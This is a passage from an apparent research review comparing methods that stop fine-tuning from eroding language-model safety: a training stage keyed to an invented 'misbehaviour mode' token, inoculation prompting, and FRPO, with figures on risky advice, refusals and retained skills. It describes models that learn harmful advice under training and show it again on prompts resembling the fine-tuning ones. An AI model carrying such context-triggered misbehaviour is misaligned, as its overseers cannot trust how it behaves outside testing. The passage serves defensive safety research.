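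The safeguard was an extra stage of training before fine-tuning. This stage trained the model on documents about a special mode, marked by a newly invented token, in which AI systems may misbehave. The fine-tuning prompts then placed the model in this mode, and the later tests left the token out. When the documents covered several kinds of bad behaviour, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning prompts but not the extra documents. On broader tests, the rate of misbehaviour was 17% with the documents and 41% without them.

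The styles still carried over to the tests, though by varying amounts. This is evidence against a general slowdown, but not conclusive, because writing in capitals may be much easier to learn than giving risky advice. A model could have fully learned the style while still in the early stages of learning to give the advice.

The safeguard partly failed on prompts that resembled the ones used in fine-tuning, which brought back some of the bad behaviour even without the token. This is further evidence that the model had learned the behaviour and was showing it less often in ordinary contexts. To measure this directly, a researcher could test each model with its own fine-tuning prompt in place. If both models give risky advice equally often in that test, they have learned the training data about equally well, and a difference without the prompt is more likely to come from the safeguard.

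The team also tested inoculation prompting, a simpler method that needs no extra training stage. They fine-tuned the model with a prompt to give harmful advice, then tested it without that prompt. This reduced risky advice more than the team's own method did, performed about as well on the broader tests and carried over the styles better. The team's own method didn't work reliably on models with 30 and 550 billion parameters.

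Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, checked whether their method preserved safety only because the model learned less during later fine-tuning. The method, FRPO, gives a model safety training that should survive that fine-tuning. Ordinary RL raises the reward of the current model, while FRPO also tries to keep the reward high for models within a small KL divergence of it. The team fine-tuned Mistral models on school maths problems after each kind of safety training. The FRPO model still refused more harmful requests than the ordinary RL model. Its maths score rose from 48.7% to 56.2%, while the ordinary RL model's rose from 48.4% to 55.5%. Since the two models learned the maths about equally well, slower learning doesn't explain the difference in safety.

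The effect was larger when models learned maths with the two methods and were then fine-tuned on programming. The model first trained with ordinary RL and the best FRPO model both began at 73% on a set of competition maths problems and finished at about 62.5% on a programming test. The ordinary RL model fell to 42.3% in maths, while the FRPO model kept 64.5%. The other FRPO settings finished between 44.5% and 63.1% in maths, with similar programming scores.

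These experiments also show a limit of KL divergence as a comparison point. Across 48 combinations of fine-tuning settings, the FRPO model retained more of its safety reward than the ordinary model, even when both had a similar KL divergence from their starting points. How much a model forgets at a given KL divergence therefore depends on how it was trained before fine-tuning.
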